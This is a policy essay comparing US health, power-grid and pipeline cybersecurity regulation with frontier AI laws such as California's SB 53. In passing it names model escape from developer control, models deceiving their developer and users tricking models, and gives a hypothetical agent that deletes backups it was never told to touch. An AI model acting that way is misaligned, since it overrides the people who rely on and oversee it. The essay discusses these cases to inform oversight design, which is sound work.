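# What AI Oversight Can Borrow from Health, Power Grid and Pipeline Cybersecurity Regulation

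## The three regimes and the AI laws now in force

The United States has no general cybersecurity law for private companies. Congress and the federal agencies regulate one sector at a time, often after something in that sector has gone wrong. GAO's *Cybersecurity Regulations* (2026), a review by the audit office of the US Congress, identified 117 federal cybersecurity regulations. According to the trade news site Cybersecurity Dive, they come from 37 agencies and cover nine sectors.

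Three of these regimes make a useful comparison because their designs differ so much. The HIPAA Security Rule protects electronic health information in more than a million organisations, from national insurers to small dental practices. The NERC CIP standards protect the high-voltage power grid, and the industry plays a large part in writing them. Pipeline operators must follow security directives, which are binding orders that the Transportation Security Administration (TSA) can issue without the usual public comment.

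Governments now face a similar design problem with frontier AI developers, companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI that train AI models at or near the highest capability available. There are only a handful of these companies, and nobody yet understands the risks of their products as well as engineers understand the risks of a pipeline. *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI* (Mitch, Malone and colleagues, 2025) examined seven American security regimes with these companies in mind, including those for the nuclear, chemical and health care industries. It found that oversight bodies had established the regimes because they believed market forces alone would not produce adequate safeguards. The oversight bodies for health care, the grid and pipelines each came to that belief in a different way.

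### Health records: the HIPAA Security Rule

Congress passed the Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act (HIPAA) in 1996. Much of the Act dealt with helping people keep their health insurance when they changed jobs. Another part aimed to save money on paperwork by having hospitals, doctors and insurers exchange bills and claims electronically in standard formats. Legislators saw that electronic records would be easier to copy, lose and misuse than paper ones, so the Act required the Department of Health and Human Services to write security standards along with the formats.

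The department published the final Security Rule in February 2003, and most organisations had until April 2005 to comply, so the first enforceable duty came nearly nine years after the statute. The rule protects information about an identifiable person's health, care or payment for care that an organisation holds or sends electronically. Organisations must keep that information confidential, protect it from improper changes and keep it available to the people who need it.

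The rule binds health plans, health care providers that bill electronically, and clearinghouses, which convert billing data from one format to another. In 2009 Congress extended direct liability to "business associates", the contractors that handle health data for others, such as billing firms and cloud hosts. With them included, the rule covers more than one million organisations, most of them small.

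The Office for Civil Rights (OCR), part of the same department, enforces the rule. Its name reflects its original work on discrimination in health and welfare programmes. It later took on medical privacy, and in 2009 the department gave it the Security Rule too. The regime grew out of worry about where a new technology was heading rather than from any single breach. Of the three regimes, its origin is the closest to that of the AI laws.

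### The power grid: the NERC CIP standards

The grid regime grew out of two blackouts. After the first, which cut power to much of the north-eastern United States and part of Canada in 1965, utilities set up a council to coordinate their operations. That council became the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC). Its standards were voluntary for almost four decades. A utility that ignored them faced no legal penalty, though neighbouring utilities might complain, since a failure on one network can spread to the next.

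On 14 August 2003 a second blackout cut power to about 50 million people in the United States and Ontario. It started in Ohio, where high-voltage lines sagged into overgrown trees. A software fault had disabled the alarms in the local utility's control room, so its operators did not realise how much of their network they were losing. A joint American and Canadian task force found no sign that an attacker had caused the failure, but it found that companies had broken NERC's voluntary standards. The first recommendation in its final report was to make such standards mandatory and enforceable.

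Congress did so in the Energy Policy Act of 2005. The Act let the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) certify one organisation to write and enforce reliability standards for the grid. The disaster that prompted this change involved trees and a software bug, not hackers, but the Act expressly counted protection against cyberattack as part of reliability. FERC chose NERC in 2006 and approved the first mandatory set of Critical Infrastructure Protection standards, the "CIP" in NERC CIP, in January 2008.

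The standards apply to the owners, operators and users of the "bulk-power system", the statute's term for, roughly, large power stations, high-voltage lines and the control centres that run them. The term excludes the local wires that bring electricity to homes. NERC and six regional bodies under it check compliance and propose penalties. FERC supervises them and can also act on its own. Several Canadian provinces enforce NERC's standards under their own laws.

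The regime's rules are still changing. On 10 September 2026 FERC approved a new version of the physical security standard, with ten requirements and a deadline of 1 October 2028, according to *CIP-014-4 Approved* (2026), a post by Ampyx Cyber, a consultancy that advises utilities. A bill before Congress, H.R. 2594, would create the same type of sector-led standards body for water utilities, according to Ampyx Cyber's *Water Cybersecurity Regulation* (2026), while a rival bill would give the power directly to the Environmental Protection Agency.

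### Pipelines: the TSA security directives

Congress created TSA, the agency that screens airport passengers, after the attacks of 11 September 2001 and made it responsible for the security of transport in general, including pipelines. TSA relied on voluntary guidelines for pipeline cybersecurity. It did not track how many companies adopted them, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Cybersecurity* (2026), and critics called the approach unenforceable and its results uneven.

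In May 2021 a criminal group named DarkSide attacked Colonial Pipeline's business computers with ransomware, software that locks a victim's files until the victim pays. Colonial was unsure how far the intruders had got, so it shut down the pipeline. The 5,500-mile pipeline, which supplied fuel to the East Coast, stayed shut for about a week, and petrol stations across the south-east ran out of fuel.

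TSA issued its first binding pipeline directive later that month. *Ratification of Security Directive* (2021), a notice from TSA's parent department, the Department of Homeland Security (DHS), records that an oversight board ratified the directive on 3 July. A second directive followed that summer. Together they required operators of critical pipelines to name a cybersecurity coordinator, report incidents, assess their own weaknesses and put a list of prescribed defences in place. TSA could move this fast because its governing statute lets it issue security orders in an emergency without first publishing a draft for comment.

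The directives cover only the small group of operators that TSA has designated as critical, and TSA both writes the rules and enforces them. According to PolicyRisk, a site that tracks regulatory notices, TSA estimates that its pipeline security reviews and the paperwork under the second directive involve 100 respondents a year and a total of 80,231 hours of work. That is about 800 hours each, which a pipeline company can manage but would be too much for a dental practice.

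TSA has kept renewing and revising both emergency directives, though such orders are meant to be temporary. The Congressional Research Service counts more than twenty TSA cybersecurity directives for pipelines and railways in all. In November 2024, TSA proposed a permanent replacement, *Enhancing Surface Cyber Risk Management*, through ordinary notice and public comment. The rule would cover about 293 transport operators, 115 of them pipeline facilities and systems. Pipeline operators would have to run a cyber risk management programme that TSA had approved.

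The Congressional Research Service found that TSA had not finalised that rule by late June 2026, and said the Trump administration's drive to cut regulation could delay it further. DHS's *2026 Statement of Regulatory Priorities* (2026) names three rules that TSA meant to issue in fiscal year 2026, on driving licences, drones and the vetting of transport workers, but not the pipeline rule. Energy companies still count the directives among their obligations. Ampyx Cyber's *CIRCIA Harmonization* (2026) describes a panel in July 2026 at which industry representatives listed them beside the NERC CIP standards as a source of overlapping reports. No final rule appears to have followed since, and emergency orders are still in use instead of a permanent regulation more than five years after the Colonial attack.

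### AI oversight in December 2026

Frontier AI has had no incident like the Colonial Pipeline attack, at least none that led to a statute. California's SB 53 of September 2025, the first American law on the subject, is based on predicted harm. In its opening findings, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), the legislature warned that advanced systems could acquire capabilities that pose catastrophic risks, through misuse or malfunction. It also noted that the major developers already published safety documents voluntarily, but not all of them did so consistently or in enough detail, a complaint that would have been familiar at TSA in 2021.

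SB 53 defines a "frontier developer" as anyone who has trained, or started to train, a general-purpose model using more than 10^26 arithmetic operations, counting any later rounds of training. Most of the demanding duties fall on "large" frontier developers, which, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. The law uses computing power as a stand-in for capability. Whether it is a good one is debatable, but it keeps the group small for now. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*, a law firm's briefing from 2026, reports that a handful of models exceed the threshold and cites projections of about 30 by 2027 and over 200 by 2030.

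The law aims to prevent harm from "catastrophic risk", which it defines as a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute materially to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; a cyberattack or serious crime that the model carries out without meaningful human oversight; or a model's escape from the control of its developer or user.

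This remit is wider than that of the three older regimes, which mainly protect computer systems from intruders and failures. AI developers need this protection too, above all for model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, because anyone who copies them can run the model. But SB 53 requires each large developer to publish a safety framework describing how it assesses and limits severe risks from its models, and securing the weights is only one of the ten topics the framework must address. Most of the others concern what the model can do and how the company decides whether to release it. Cybersecurity rules offer direct precedents for protecting the weights and much looser ones for the other topics.

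New York and Illinois have since passed laws similar to California's. The European Union's AI Act instead sets general duties for developers of the most capable models, and a Code of Practice, with a chapter on safety and security, sets out one way to meet them. *Frontier AI safety regulations* (Kodama and Chen, 2026), a guide by the evaluation organisation METR for laboratory staff, compares the Code with California's SB 53. It describes New York's RAISE Act as close to SB 53, except that it requires more detailed frameworks and faster incident reports.

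| Law | Covers | Main duties | Enforcer |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 (in force since January 2026) | Developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations; stricter duties above $500 million in annual revenue | Publish and follow a safety framework (large developers); publish a transparency report with each new model; report critical safety incidents; protect whistleblowers | California Attorney General; the state Office of Emergency Services receives reports |
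| New York RAISE Act (from 1 January 2027) | Large developers, on much the same definition as California's | Publish a more detailed safety framework; report critical safety incidents faster than in California | New York Attorney General; an office in the state Department of Financial Services receives filings |
| Illinois SB 315 (from 1 January 2027; frameworks and audits from 1 January 2028) | Same thresholds for computing power and revenue as California | File a disclosure statement with the state (large developers); report critical safety incidents; protect whistleblowers; from 2028, publish a safety framework and pay for a yearly independent audit (large developers) | Illinois Attorney General; the state emergency management agency receives filings |
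| EU Code of Practice, safety and security chapter (signatories expected to comply since August 2025) | Developers that sign it; the AI Act itself binds developers of models trained with at least 10^25 operations and deployed in the EU, unless the AI Office grants a waiver | Assess and manage severe risks; set a security goal and meet it; engage outside evaluators; report serious incidents | European Commission, through its AI Office, with enforcement due from August 2026 |

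The attorney general enforces the law in all three states. *Landmark laws for AI transparency* describes that role in California, and in Illinois the attorney general has exclusive enforcement power, according to a summary from the technology vendor Carahsoft. None of the states could give the job to an agency with a long record of supervising AI companies, because no such agency exists. California's Office of Emergency Services, which receives the incident reports, normally deals with wildfires and earthquakes.

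Illinois has gone furthest. *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, a briefing from the law firm Morrison Foerster, singles out the yearly audit as the feature that California and New York lack. Illinois also comes closer than California to a registration system. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, as the state Senate passed it, bars large developers from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in Illinois without a current disclosure statement on file.

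A company can refuse to sign the EU Code, as Meta did, but the AI Act still binds it. Signing is in effect the easier way to comply with the Act. According to Kodama and Chen, a company that does not sign must show by other adequate means that it complies, and it may face more requests for information from the AI Office.

As of early December 2026, Congress has passed no statute that sets safety duties for frontier AI developers. General law, including the ban on deceptive business practices that the Federal Trade Commission enforces, still applies to them but does not address the risks that SB 53 lists. In a December 2025 executive order, President Donald Trump directed the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and asked for a legislative proposal to override many of them. An executive order cannot repeal a state statute, and the state laws remain on the books.

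The closest thing to a federal reporting duty for AI developers would come from a cybersecurity law, the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act of 2022. It ordered a rule requiring companies in all 16 critical infrastructure sectors to report serious cyber incidents to the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency. The agency's draft rule would cover about 316,000 entities. The agency missed the October 2025 deadline for a final rule and had not issued one by June 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service. Information technology is one of the 16 sectors, so a large AI developer would probably have to report the theft of its model weights, but the rule probably wouldn't cover a model that deceived its own developer without an intruder's involvement.

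Without a federal law, the states set the terms for everyone. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) calls the three state laws a de facto national standard, because developers of advanced models will operate in those states as well as in the rest of the country. That seems right as a description of what companies will do, but a single act of Congress could displace the standard. The California and Illinois laws each let a developer meet the state's incident-reporting duty by following a federal rule that the state has recognised as at least equivalent. In Illinois, the federal rule must also require independent audits.

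### The decisions a designer faces

Whoever writes the next AI law, in Congress or in a fourth state, will have to settle questions that health, grid and pipeline regulators have already answered in some way. Mitch and colleagues sort the essentials of a security regime into four groups: an institution with enough authority and expertise, security requirements, ways to verify compliance, and means of enforcement. They found that when regulators neglect one of these, compliance suffers and security gaps become more frequent.

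Those categories are broad, and the choices within them are easier to consider one at a time. A designer first needs a test for whether a feature that works for hospitals or pipelines would work for a few AI companies. The designer then decides which developers and systems to cover, whether to state requirements as general headings or specific measures, who writes and who revises the rules, how to audit developers and penalise failures, how to take in complaints and incident reports, and what emergency powers to give the government.

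## Testing a feature before borrowing it

Suppose a legislator proposes that AI developers assess their own risks, as hospitals do, or that an industry body draft AI standards, as NERC does for the grid. The usual argument, that another sector already does it, is not enough, because the feature may never have worked well there or may have depended on circumstances that AI developers do not share.

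A designer can guard against both mistakes with a two-step test. The first step is to check whether the feature worked in its own sector, meaning that it reduced harm or at least changed what companies did. The second is to check whether the conditions that made it work also hold for frontier AI. A feature that passes only the first step may still be worth borrowing after a redesign, because the designer then knows which condition is missing.

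### Did security laws reduce breaches?

*The Efficacy of Cybersecurity Regulation*, by the law professor David Thaw (2014), is one of the few attempts to measure this. It compares two kinds of law. HIPAA, and the Gramm-Leach-Bliley Act for financial companies, require an organisation to assess its own risks, write a security plan and follow it. State breach notification laws, which began to take effect in 2003, require a company to tell people when it has lost their data. They exempt encrypted data, so in practice they push companies towards one specific measure, encryption.

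Hospitals and banks already had security duties under HIPAA or Gramm-Leach-Bliley when the notification laws took effect, while most other companies had no security law. Thaw could therefore compare health and finance, which were under both kinds of law, with everyone else, who were under notification laws alone. He took 2,107 breaches at American organisations between 2000 and 2010 from a public database that volunteers helped to compile. Of these, 810 were in health and finance.

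The data contain few reports from before mid-2004. The number of reports then rose until about mid-2008, as more states passed notification laws and companies learned of their duties. Thaw assumed that by then companies were reporting everything they should. He fitted a straight line to each group's monthly breaches from mid-2008 to the end of 2010.

Breaches fell almost four times as fast among organisations subject only to notification laws. Thaw nevertheless took this as evidence in favour of HIPAA and Gramm-Leach-Bliley. He reasoned that no organisation can prevent every breach, so each has limited room to improve, and hospitals and banks had already made some of their possible improvements under these earlier laws. He concluded that both kinds of law together may be as much as four times more effective than notification laws alone.

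The argument works only if both groups had equal incentives and equal resources to improve. Otherwise, hospitals and banks may have been slower to fix their problems, which would explain the slower fall equally well. The fall in health and finance was also too small to distinguish from chance (p = 0.12), which Thaw attributed to a few unusual months. He acknowledged that moving the starting date changes the size of the gap, though health and finance always had the shallower slope. He also pooled hospitals with banks, so the result cannot isolate HIPAA's effect. The "four times" figure is the ratio of the two slopes, not a count of breaches prevented, and it is weak evidence that HIPAA works.

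Thaw's interviews are more convincing. In 2008 and 2009, he and his colleagues interviewed the heads of information security at nine large organisations. Five brought up notification laws without prompting. One, at a large health care organisation, said it had encrypted 40,000 laptops in a very short time because of the laws. Another said that security spending had moved to encryption, with little thought about whether anyone used the data. Thaw compared this to securing the bank vault and leaving the back window open. The laws clearly changed what companies did, whether or not they reduced the number of breaches.

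Later studies are less encouraging. Grindal's 2021 dissertation, *What Work?*, used breach reports required by states to look for a change in the trend after each of four government interventions. Grindal found no effect from the HITECH Act of 2009, which extended HIPAA to business associates, from a Massachusetts data security law, or from a Federal Trade Commission case against the hotel company Wyndham. The fourth intervention, New York's cybersecurity rules for financial companies, was followed by about 27 fewer breaches in the next year. Grindal suggested that differences in scope, content and penalties might explain the different results.

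All 50 states now have notification laws. Brad Greenwood and Paul Vaaler found that these laws had little to no effect on security, according to George Mason University's *George Mason research reveals massive failures in U.S. cybersecurity laws* (2024).

The statistical evidence on HIPAA therefore consists of one weakly supported inference in its favour and one study that found no effect from its biggest reform. None of this work covers the grid or pipelines. The method would struggle there because successful attacks are so rare that several years without one prove little.

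### Change Healthcare and the trouble with counting

In February 2024 criminals attacked Change Healthcare, a subsidiary of the insurer UnitedHealth Group, with ransomware. Change was the largest US processor of medical claims, and HIPAA applied to it both as a clearinghouse and as a contractor to other health organisations. UnitedHealth's chief executive, Andrew Witty, told Congress that the attackers got in through a remote-access portal that lacked multi-factor authentication (a second proof of identity on top of a password). HIPAA's Security Rule required organisations to verify who was logging in but did not specify multi-factor authentication.

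The attack disrupted hospitals and doctors across the country. OCR announced an investigation on 13 March, according to *Change Healthcare Cyberattack* (2024), a briefing by the law firm Ropes & Gray. HIPAA Journal, a trade publication, reports that a court has allowed a case by Nebraska's attorney general to proceed. *Investor suit says UnitedHealth ignored governance, cybersecurity gaps for years* (Hughes, 2026) describes a suit in which two shareholder groups allege that UnitedHealth ignored security lapses that led to the attack.

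One breach does not show that a rule is useless, because nobody knows how many others the rule prevented. But legal coverage was not enough to ensure basic security at Change Healthcare, which held records on more than half the US population. Nearly two decades after the Security Rule took effect, the company still had a remote-access portal without multi-factor authentication.

The case also shows that breach statistics can be badly misleading. This was the largest health data breach in American history, but in August 2024 it was among the smallest on OCR's public list. Change's first breach report to OCR, filed in July 2024, gave the number of people affected as 500, the minimum for inclusion on the list, according to the compliance vendor Compliancy Group's *Where Are HHS Resources for the Change Healthcare Cyberattack?*. HealthExec's *Feds make it official* reported that the official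 figure became 100 million that autumn. PYMNTS's *US Health Dept Says UnitedHealth Hack Impacted 192.7 Million Consumers’ Data* reported that the company raised its estimate to 190 million in January 2025 and settled on 192.7 million that August.

More generally, changes in reporting rules distort breach counts. Suppose an industry suffers 100 breaches a year and reports 20 of them. A new law then requires companies to improve their security and report breaches. The next year they suffer 70 breaches and report 56. Breaches have fallen by 30 percent, but the official count has nearly tripled. HITECH likewise tightened HIPAA and added a duty to report breaches at the same time. Grindal tried to control for changes in reporting requirements, but a simple before-and-after comparison would make almost any such law look like a failure. Better detection also raises the count, since a company that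 starts to monitor its network will find intrusions it used to miss.

One way around this is to measure something companies do not report themselves. *The Effects of Privacy Regulation on the Supply of Stolen Data* (Frailey, 2024) tracked stolen data on illicit markets and found that the GDPR, the European Union's data protection law, had substantially reduced the supply.

AI regulators will soon face the same problem. New York and Illinois will add their reporting duties to California's in January 2027, and that alone will probably increase the number of incident reports. An increase would not show that models had become more dangerous or that the laws had failed.

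### What to accept as evidence

Mitch and colleagues at the research organisation RAND faced the same shortage of data. They combined case studies of existing security regimes (they count seven, but their table lists eight) with reviews of earlier research and 17 interviews with people from government, the AI industry and cybersecurity. They could not draw firm conclusions about which approach produces the best security, because there is too little public data on how secure the regulated companies are. They also warned that some features of the regimes may be political compromises rather than deliberate design choices.

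Their four essentials of a security regime therefore rest mainly on how well companies complied with the rules, and companies can comply without being secure. In the payment card industry, companies must have their networks scanned for weaknesses. Mitch and colleagues cite tests in which some scanners missed known flaws, so companies with serious weaknesses still received certificates. Companies' own claims of compliance are even less reliable. *Beyond the IT Checklist* (Jablonski, Wells and colleagues, 2026) cites an industry survey of defence contractors in which 69 percent claimed to meet the required security standard but only 30 percent had passed a verified assessment.

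A practical standard for step one is whether a feature produced what it was meant to produce. Requiring proof of reduced harm would rule out almost every feature, including ones that probably help. A reporting duty should bring in reports that someone acts on, and an audit should find failings that the company then fixes. The 40,000 encrypted laptops are evidence of this sort, and so are unwanted effects, such as utilities changing their equipment to avoid coverage by the grid standards. Because this evidence is modest, the designer should write the law so that a later legislature can test whether the feature worked.

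### Do the conditions hold for AI?

Five conditions matter most for step two.

**Number of companies.** HIPAA covers so many organisations that the government cannot inspect them routinely. Instead, it relies on complaints, breach reports and occasional audits, and leaves most organisations to assess themselves. There are few enough frontier AI developers that a regulator could visit each one every year and know its systems in some detail, so AI oversight does not need to copy the features of HIPAA that exist only because of its scale.

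Regulating so few companies also has drawbacks. Incidents will be too rare to reveal a trend, and many of the people who understand frontier models best work for the companies being regulated. A regulator will hesitate to suspend a developer if a large part of the economy depends on its models.

Common rules suit companies that are similar. Mitch and colleagues point to the payment card industry, where shops, banks and processors handle much the same data and can follow one detailed standard. Frontier developers train and run their models in similar ways, but how they protect them varies more. The security frameworks of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft draw on various standards, including a federal catalogue of controls and an accountants' standard for service companies.

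**Do experts agree on what works?** Security specialists broadly agree on the basic defences for a computer network: limit who can reach sensitive systems, require strong authentication, fix known flaws and watch for intruders. Much of this applies to protecting model weights, but even there Mitch and colleagues chose not to specify detailed controls for AI developers, because good practice is still changing. Experts agree much less on how to make the model itself behave safely. Testers can show that a model will do something dangerous, but they don't yet have a test that rules out dangerous behaviour.

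**Whether the regulator can judge a company's work.** When a company writes its own security plan, someone outside the company needs to be able to recognise a bad one. OCR has had too few people for this. Its investigative staff shrank by 30 percent between 2010 and 2023, to 60 at one point, while complaints and incidents rose substantially. A regulator's expertise can also become outdated. A review that Mitch and colleagues cite found that the Department of Homeland Security had not updated its cybersecurity guidance for chemical plants in more than a decade.

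Thaw argues that Congress deliberately gave industry a part in writing the HIPAA rules because private companies know more about threats and defences than regulators do. By his account, Congress accepted some risk that industry would capture the process. The knowledge gap is probably wider in AI, since a developer may be the only organisation that has studied its newest model before release.

The federal government has started to build some of its own expertise. A 2026 executive order directs the National Security Agency and other bodies to develop classified tests of AI models' hacking abilities and to set a threshold for government review before release. The legal site Just Security welcomed the tests but said the order's main flaw was that it didn't make the review mandatory. The Federation of American Scientists (FAS) objected that nobody in the process had the technical expertise to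 catch errors, and proposed having federally funded research centres act as assessors.

**Whether failures hurt outsiders.** A company has less reason to prevent a harm that falls mainly on other people. Mitch and colleagues give the example of chemical plants. More than 89 million people in the United States live or work within two miles of one. On the grid, one careless utility can black out its neighbours.

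This condition holds strongly for AI. The deaths and injuries that SB 53 aims to prevent would fall almost entirely on people outside the company. The theft of model weights is a partial exception, because developers have good commercial reasons to guard some of their most valuable property. Those reasons may justify enough security to stop an ordinary criminal but not a hostile government's intelligence service. Competition further weakens the incentive to invest in security. Mitch and colleagues note that former employees of frontier developers have described a lax attitude to safety and security, which they attributed to a wish not to slow down.

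**How fast the technology changes.** Large power equipment can stay in service for decades, so a grid standard that takes years to write can still be useful when it arrives. Leading AI developers release new models several times a year. An AI rule that followed HIPAA's timetable of nearly nine years would arrive many model generations too late. A requirement tied to one training method or safety technique could be out of date within months of its approval. Duties that don't depend on the method, such as reporting incidents, should last longer.

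### Security and safety

The result of applying the five conditions depends on what the rule is meant to protect. *Security* means protecting a system from attackers. *Safety* means preventing the product itself from causing harm, whether or not anyone has attacked it.

Regulators of physical equipment have often treated paperwork as evidence of safety. Jablonski and colleagues classified 292 American policy documents from 2000 to 2025 by the type of duty they imposed, and found that the rules mostly required planning and paperwork. The proportions are rough, because the sample leans heavily towards defence and the researchers did the classification themselves. For computer systems that control physical equipment, they found eight obligations about recovering from a failure. Seven concerned notifying the authorities or coordinating a response, and the eighth concerned keeping logs. None required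 the operator to show that its equipment could return to a safe state on its own. An AI law would repeat this mistake if it treated a published framework or a prompt incident report as evidence that a model was safe.

Security measures can create hazards. Jablonski and colleagues describe emergencies in which building control systems locked out operators who had entered the wrong password too many times. AI developers face a milder conflict between security and safety. Restricting access to a model's weights makes them harder to steal, but it also makes it harder for outside researchers to examine the model for dangerous behaviour.

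Three cases show how far cybersecurity rules can stretch.

The theft of a frontier model's weights by an intruder is a security failure, and the older regimes offer direct precedents: strict limits on access, separation of sensitive networks from ordinary ones, and monitoring for unusual transfers. The harm that follows is a safety matter, since the thief can train the model to stop refusing dangerous requests. Rules on weight security need to focus mainly on prevention because a developer cannot recall a stolen copy, whereas a pipeline company can restore its systems after an attack.

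A paying customer can misuse a model, for example by asking it for help breaking into a water utility, even when all the developer's access controls work as intended. Hospitals covered by HIPAA face a partly similar problem when a clerk uses a valid login to read a neighbour's records. They respond by limiting what each employee can see and keeping logs. Developers can likewise check who their customers are, watch for abuse and close accounts.

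A hospital can say fairly precisely which records a clerk needs, but an AI developer can't list in the same way which questions a model should answer, because a question about a software flaw may come from an attacker or from the engineer trying to fix it. HIPAA never had to address the safety questions of which requests a model should refuse and how easily a user can trick it into answering them.

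*An agent exceeds its instructions.* A company asks an AI agent, a model that carries out tasks with little supervision, to free up space on a server. The agent deletes the backups, which nobody told it to touch. No attacker or malicious customer is involved. Security practice can limit the damage, for instance by giving the agent narrow permissions and requiring a person to approve anything irreversible. The company would still need another way to find out why the agent deleted the backups and whether the next version will do the same.

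The closest precedent for that last case, an agent that goes wrong without an attacker, comes from outside cybersecurity. The mandatory standards that followed the 2003 blackout protect the grid's reliability, whether or not anyone is attacking it. The CIP standards are only one part of NERC's rulebook. The other parts cover matters such as operator training and keeping the system within safe limits, and they may be a better guide for such agents.

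### The dispute over cybersecurity as a model

Specialists disagree about how much AI oversight should take from cybersecurity. The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), part of the Commerce Department, asked the public how to hold AI companies accountable. NTIA's *Cybersecurity and Privacy Accountability Mechanisms* (2024) describes three positions among the replies. Some people thought cybersecurity and privacy regimes should not be a model for AI. Others thought the existing regimes were already broad enough to cover AI, partly because courts and companies had spent years working out what the rules meant. A third group wanted to extend them with regular audits, rewards for people who report flaws, and a standard naming scheme for AI vulnerabilities like the one for software.

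NTIA mostly agreed with the third camp. It wanted AI policy to adapt and expand existing mechanisms, but said AI also needed new approaches. It recommended making some measures mandatory, depending on the risk.

Supporters also value security specialists' habits. Tori Westerhoff works on Microsoft's AI red team, which attacks the company's own products to find their weaknesses. In Microsoft's podcast series *AI Testing and Evaluation*, Westerhoff pointed to the shared language and understanding of risk that cybersecurity has built up. AI developers lack this in some important areas. If two companies mean different things by "high" risk, a regulator will struggle to compare their safety frameworks.

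Sceptics can point to a longer history. In *Learning from other Domains to Advance AI Evaluation and Testing*, Stewart Baker, a former general counsel of the National Security Agency, traces security standards back to the 1960s, when several people began to share one computer and defence agencies worried about who could see their secrets. Many experts thought the answer was to set standards and test systems against them. Baker thinks this is still the closest thing to an answer, but calls it "at best a partial success".

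The best-documented part of that history is the Orange Book, the Defense Department's 1983 criteria for grading the security of commercial computer systems. Lipner (2015), one of its reviewers, tells the story in *The Birth and Death of the Orange Book*. The higher grades required a system to label every file by secrecy and every user by clearance, and to stop secret data from flowing to people without clearance. The government expected companies to start with a low grade, C2, and work their way up.

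By 1990 only two general-purpose operating systems had earned a grade of B2 or above. Commercial customers did not want the labels, and in an experiment with military email, a system of this type proved almost unusable. Companies and evaluators argued over what the criteria meant, and some companies wrote long design documents to satisfy the evaluators rather than to guide their own engineers.

An international scheme replaced the Orange Book around 1999 and at first worked much the same way. By then independent researchers were finding many flaws in commercial software, and products that had passed evaluation resisted attacks no better than others. In 2014 the American branch of the scheme concluded that broad evaluations of operating systems did not improve security enough to justify their cost. Lipner acknowledges that the Orange Book made companies take security more seriously, and most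 of the features it required at C2 are now common, but he thinks it did more harm than good overall.

Some of the best computer security experts of their time helped write the Orange Book, and they largely agreed with one another, but they were wrong about what customers would use and which features would stop attackers. Expert agreement, the second condition above, is therefore not enough unless someone has also tested the measures against real attacks. A government that wrote today's favourite AI safety techniques into a certification scheme could make the same mistake.

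The most common complaint about security regulation is that companies learn to tick boxes and then assume they are secure. Healey (2026), in *New Innovations for Agility in Cyber Regulation and Compliance*, an essay on the legal site Lawfare, argues that the NERC CIP standards put compliance ahead of security. His example is the requirement to log everyone who enters a server room and keep the records for 90 days. He also cites finance companies that told the White House in 2023 that their security chiefs spent 30 to 50 percent of their time on compliance. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes a similar problem in the Defense Department, where a shortage of people with deep technical knowledge causes delays and "compliance theater".

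Healey's server-room example is less damning than he suggests, because after an intrusion investigators may well want to know who entered the room. He also accepts that sector-by-sector regulation has driven "substantial improvements", though he gives no figures. Checklists set a useful minimum for companies that would otherwise do very little, and Change Healthcare might have benefited from one that included multi-factor authentication. They do less for companies that already have strong security teams and face skilled attackers, which describes the leading AI developers fairly well.

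For companies like these, Healey would replace some of the paperwork with demonstrations. Netflix switches off parts of its own systems at random, so its engineers have to build services that survive failures. A company that does this can show a regulator that it recovered from ten outages that day, which is stronger evidence than a written recovery plan. Healey was writing about cybersecurity in general, but the idea would suit the protection of model weights, since a regulator could hire skilled attackers to try to steal them. It would help less with safety, because a model that behaves well when testers try to provoke dangerous behaviour may still behave badly in situations they didn't test.

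The table compares conditions in the three older sectors with those in frontier AI. Most entries are judgements rather than measurements, and the AI column will go out of date fastest.

| Condition | Health care (HIPAA) | Power grid (NERC CIP) | Pipelines (TSA) | Frontier AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number and similarity of companies | More than a million, from small practices to national insurers | Many utilities with broadly similar equipment | About 100 critical operators with broadly similar equipment | A handful, with similar technology but different security and safety practices |
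| Agreement on which measures work | Good for basic data protection | Good | Good for office networks, less so for industrial controls | Fair for protecting weights, poor for making models behave safely |
| Regulator able to judge | Short of investigators for its size | Strong, with much of the expertise drawn from industry | Limited in 2021, after years of purely voluntary guidelines | Weak in the states, early efforts at federal level |
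| Harm to outsiders | Patients lose privacy and sometimes access to care | One utility's failure can black out others | Fuel shortages across a region | Potentially very large, and mostly outside the company |
| Speed of change | Moderate | Slow | Slow | Very fast |
| Main aim of the rules | Security of health data | Security, within a wider system of reliability rules | Security and continued operation | Security of weights and safety of the model's behaviour |

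## Deciding which developers and systems are covered

Companies test a law's coverage rule before the rest of it, because a company outside the law has no duties under it. Coverage under HIPAA depends on what an organisation does, and under the NERC CIP standards it depends on how much electricity a computer system controls. For the pipeline directives, TSA writes to the operators it considers critical.

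### How the three regimes draw the line

Whether HIPAA applies doesn't depend on an organisation's size, but a dental practice that takes only cash and sends no electronic claims isn't covered. Most organisations can therefore quickly tell whether it applies to them. Coverage also depends on who holds the data, which leaves a gap. A heart-rate record in a hospital's files is covered, but the same record in a fitness app that a customer bought directly generally isn't.

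HIPAA also covers business associates that handle the data, and they must sign a contract promising to protect it. A 2013 rule extended these duties to subcontractors, such as a billing firm's own data host. OCR's 2016 guidance applies them even to a cloud host that stores only encrypted records and has no key.

The grid standards use numerical criteria to classify computer systems as high, medium or low impact. A control centre that balances supply and demand for at least 3,000 megawatts of generation has high-impact systems. Systems that control at least 1,500 megawatts at a single power plant, enough for roughly a million homes, are medium impact. So are systems at a substation that operates at 500 kilovolts or more. Bulk-power computer systems that meet none of the criteria are low impact and face much lighter requirements.

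NERC adopted these numbers after its first approach worked poorly. The first mandatory standards, in 2008, let each utility use its own method to decide which of its assets were critical. In April 2009 NERC's chief security officer, Michael Assante, told the industry that only 29 percent of the companies that owned or ran power plants had reported at least one critical asset. Many of those plants were small, but Assante thought the figure was low enough to ask utilities to review their decisions.

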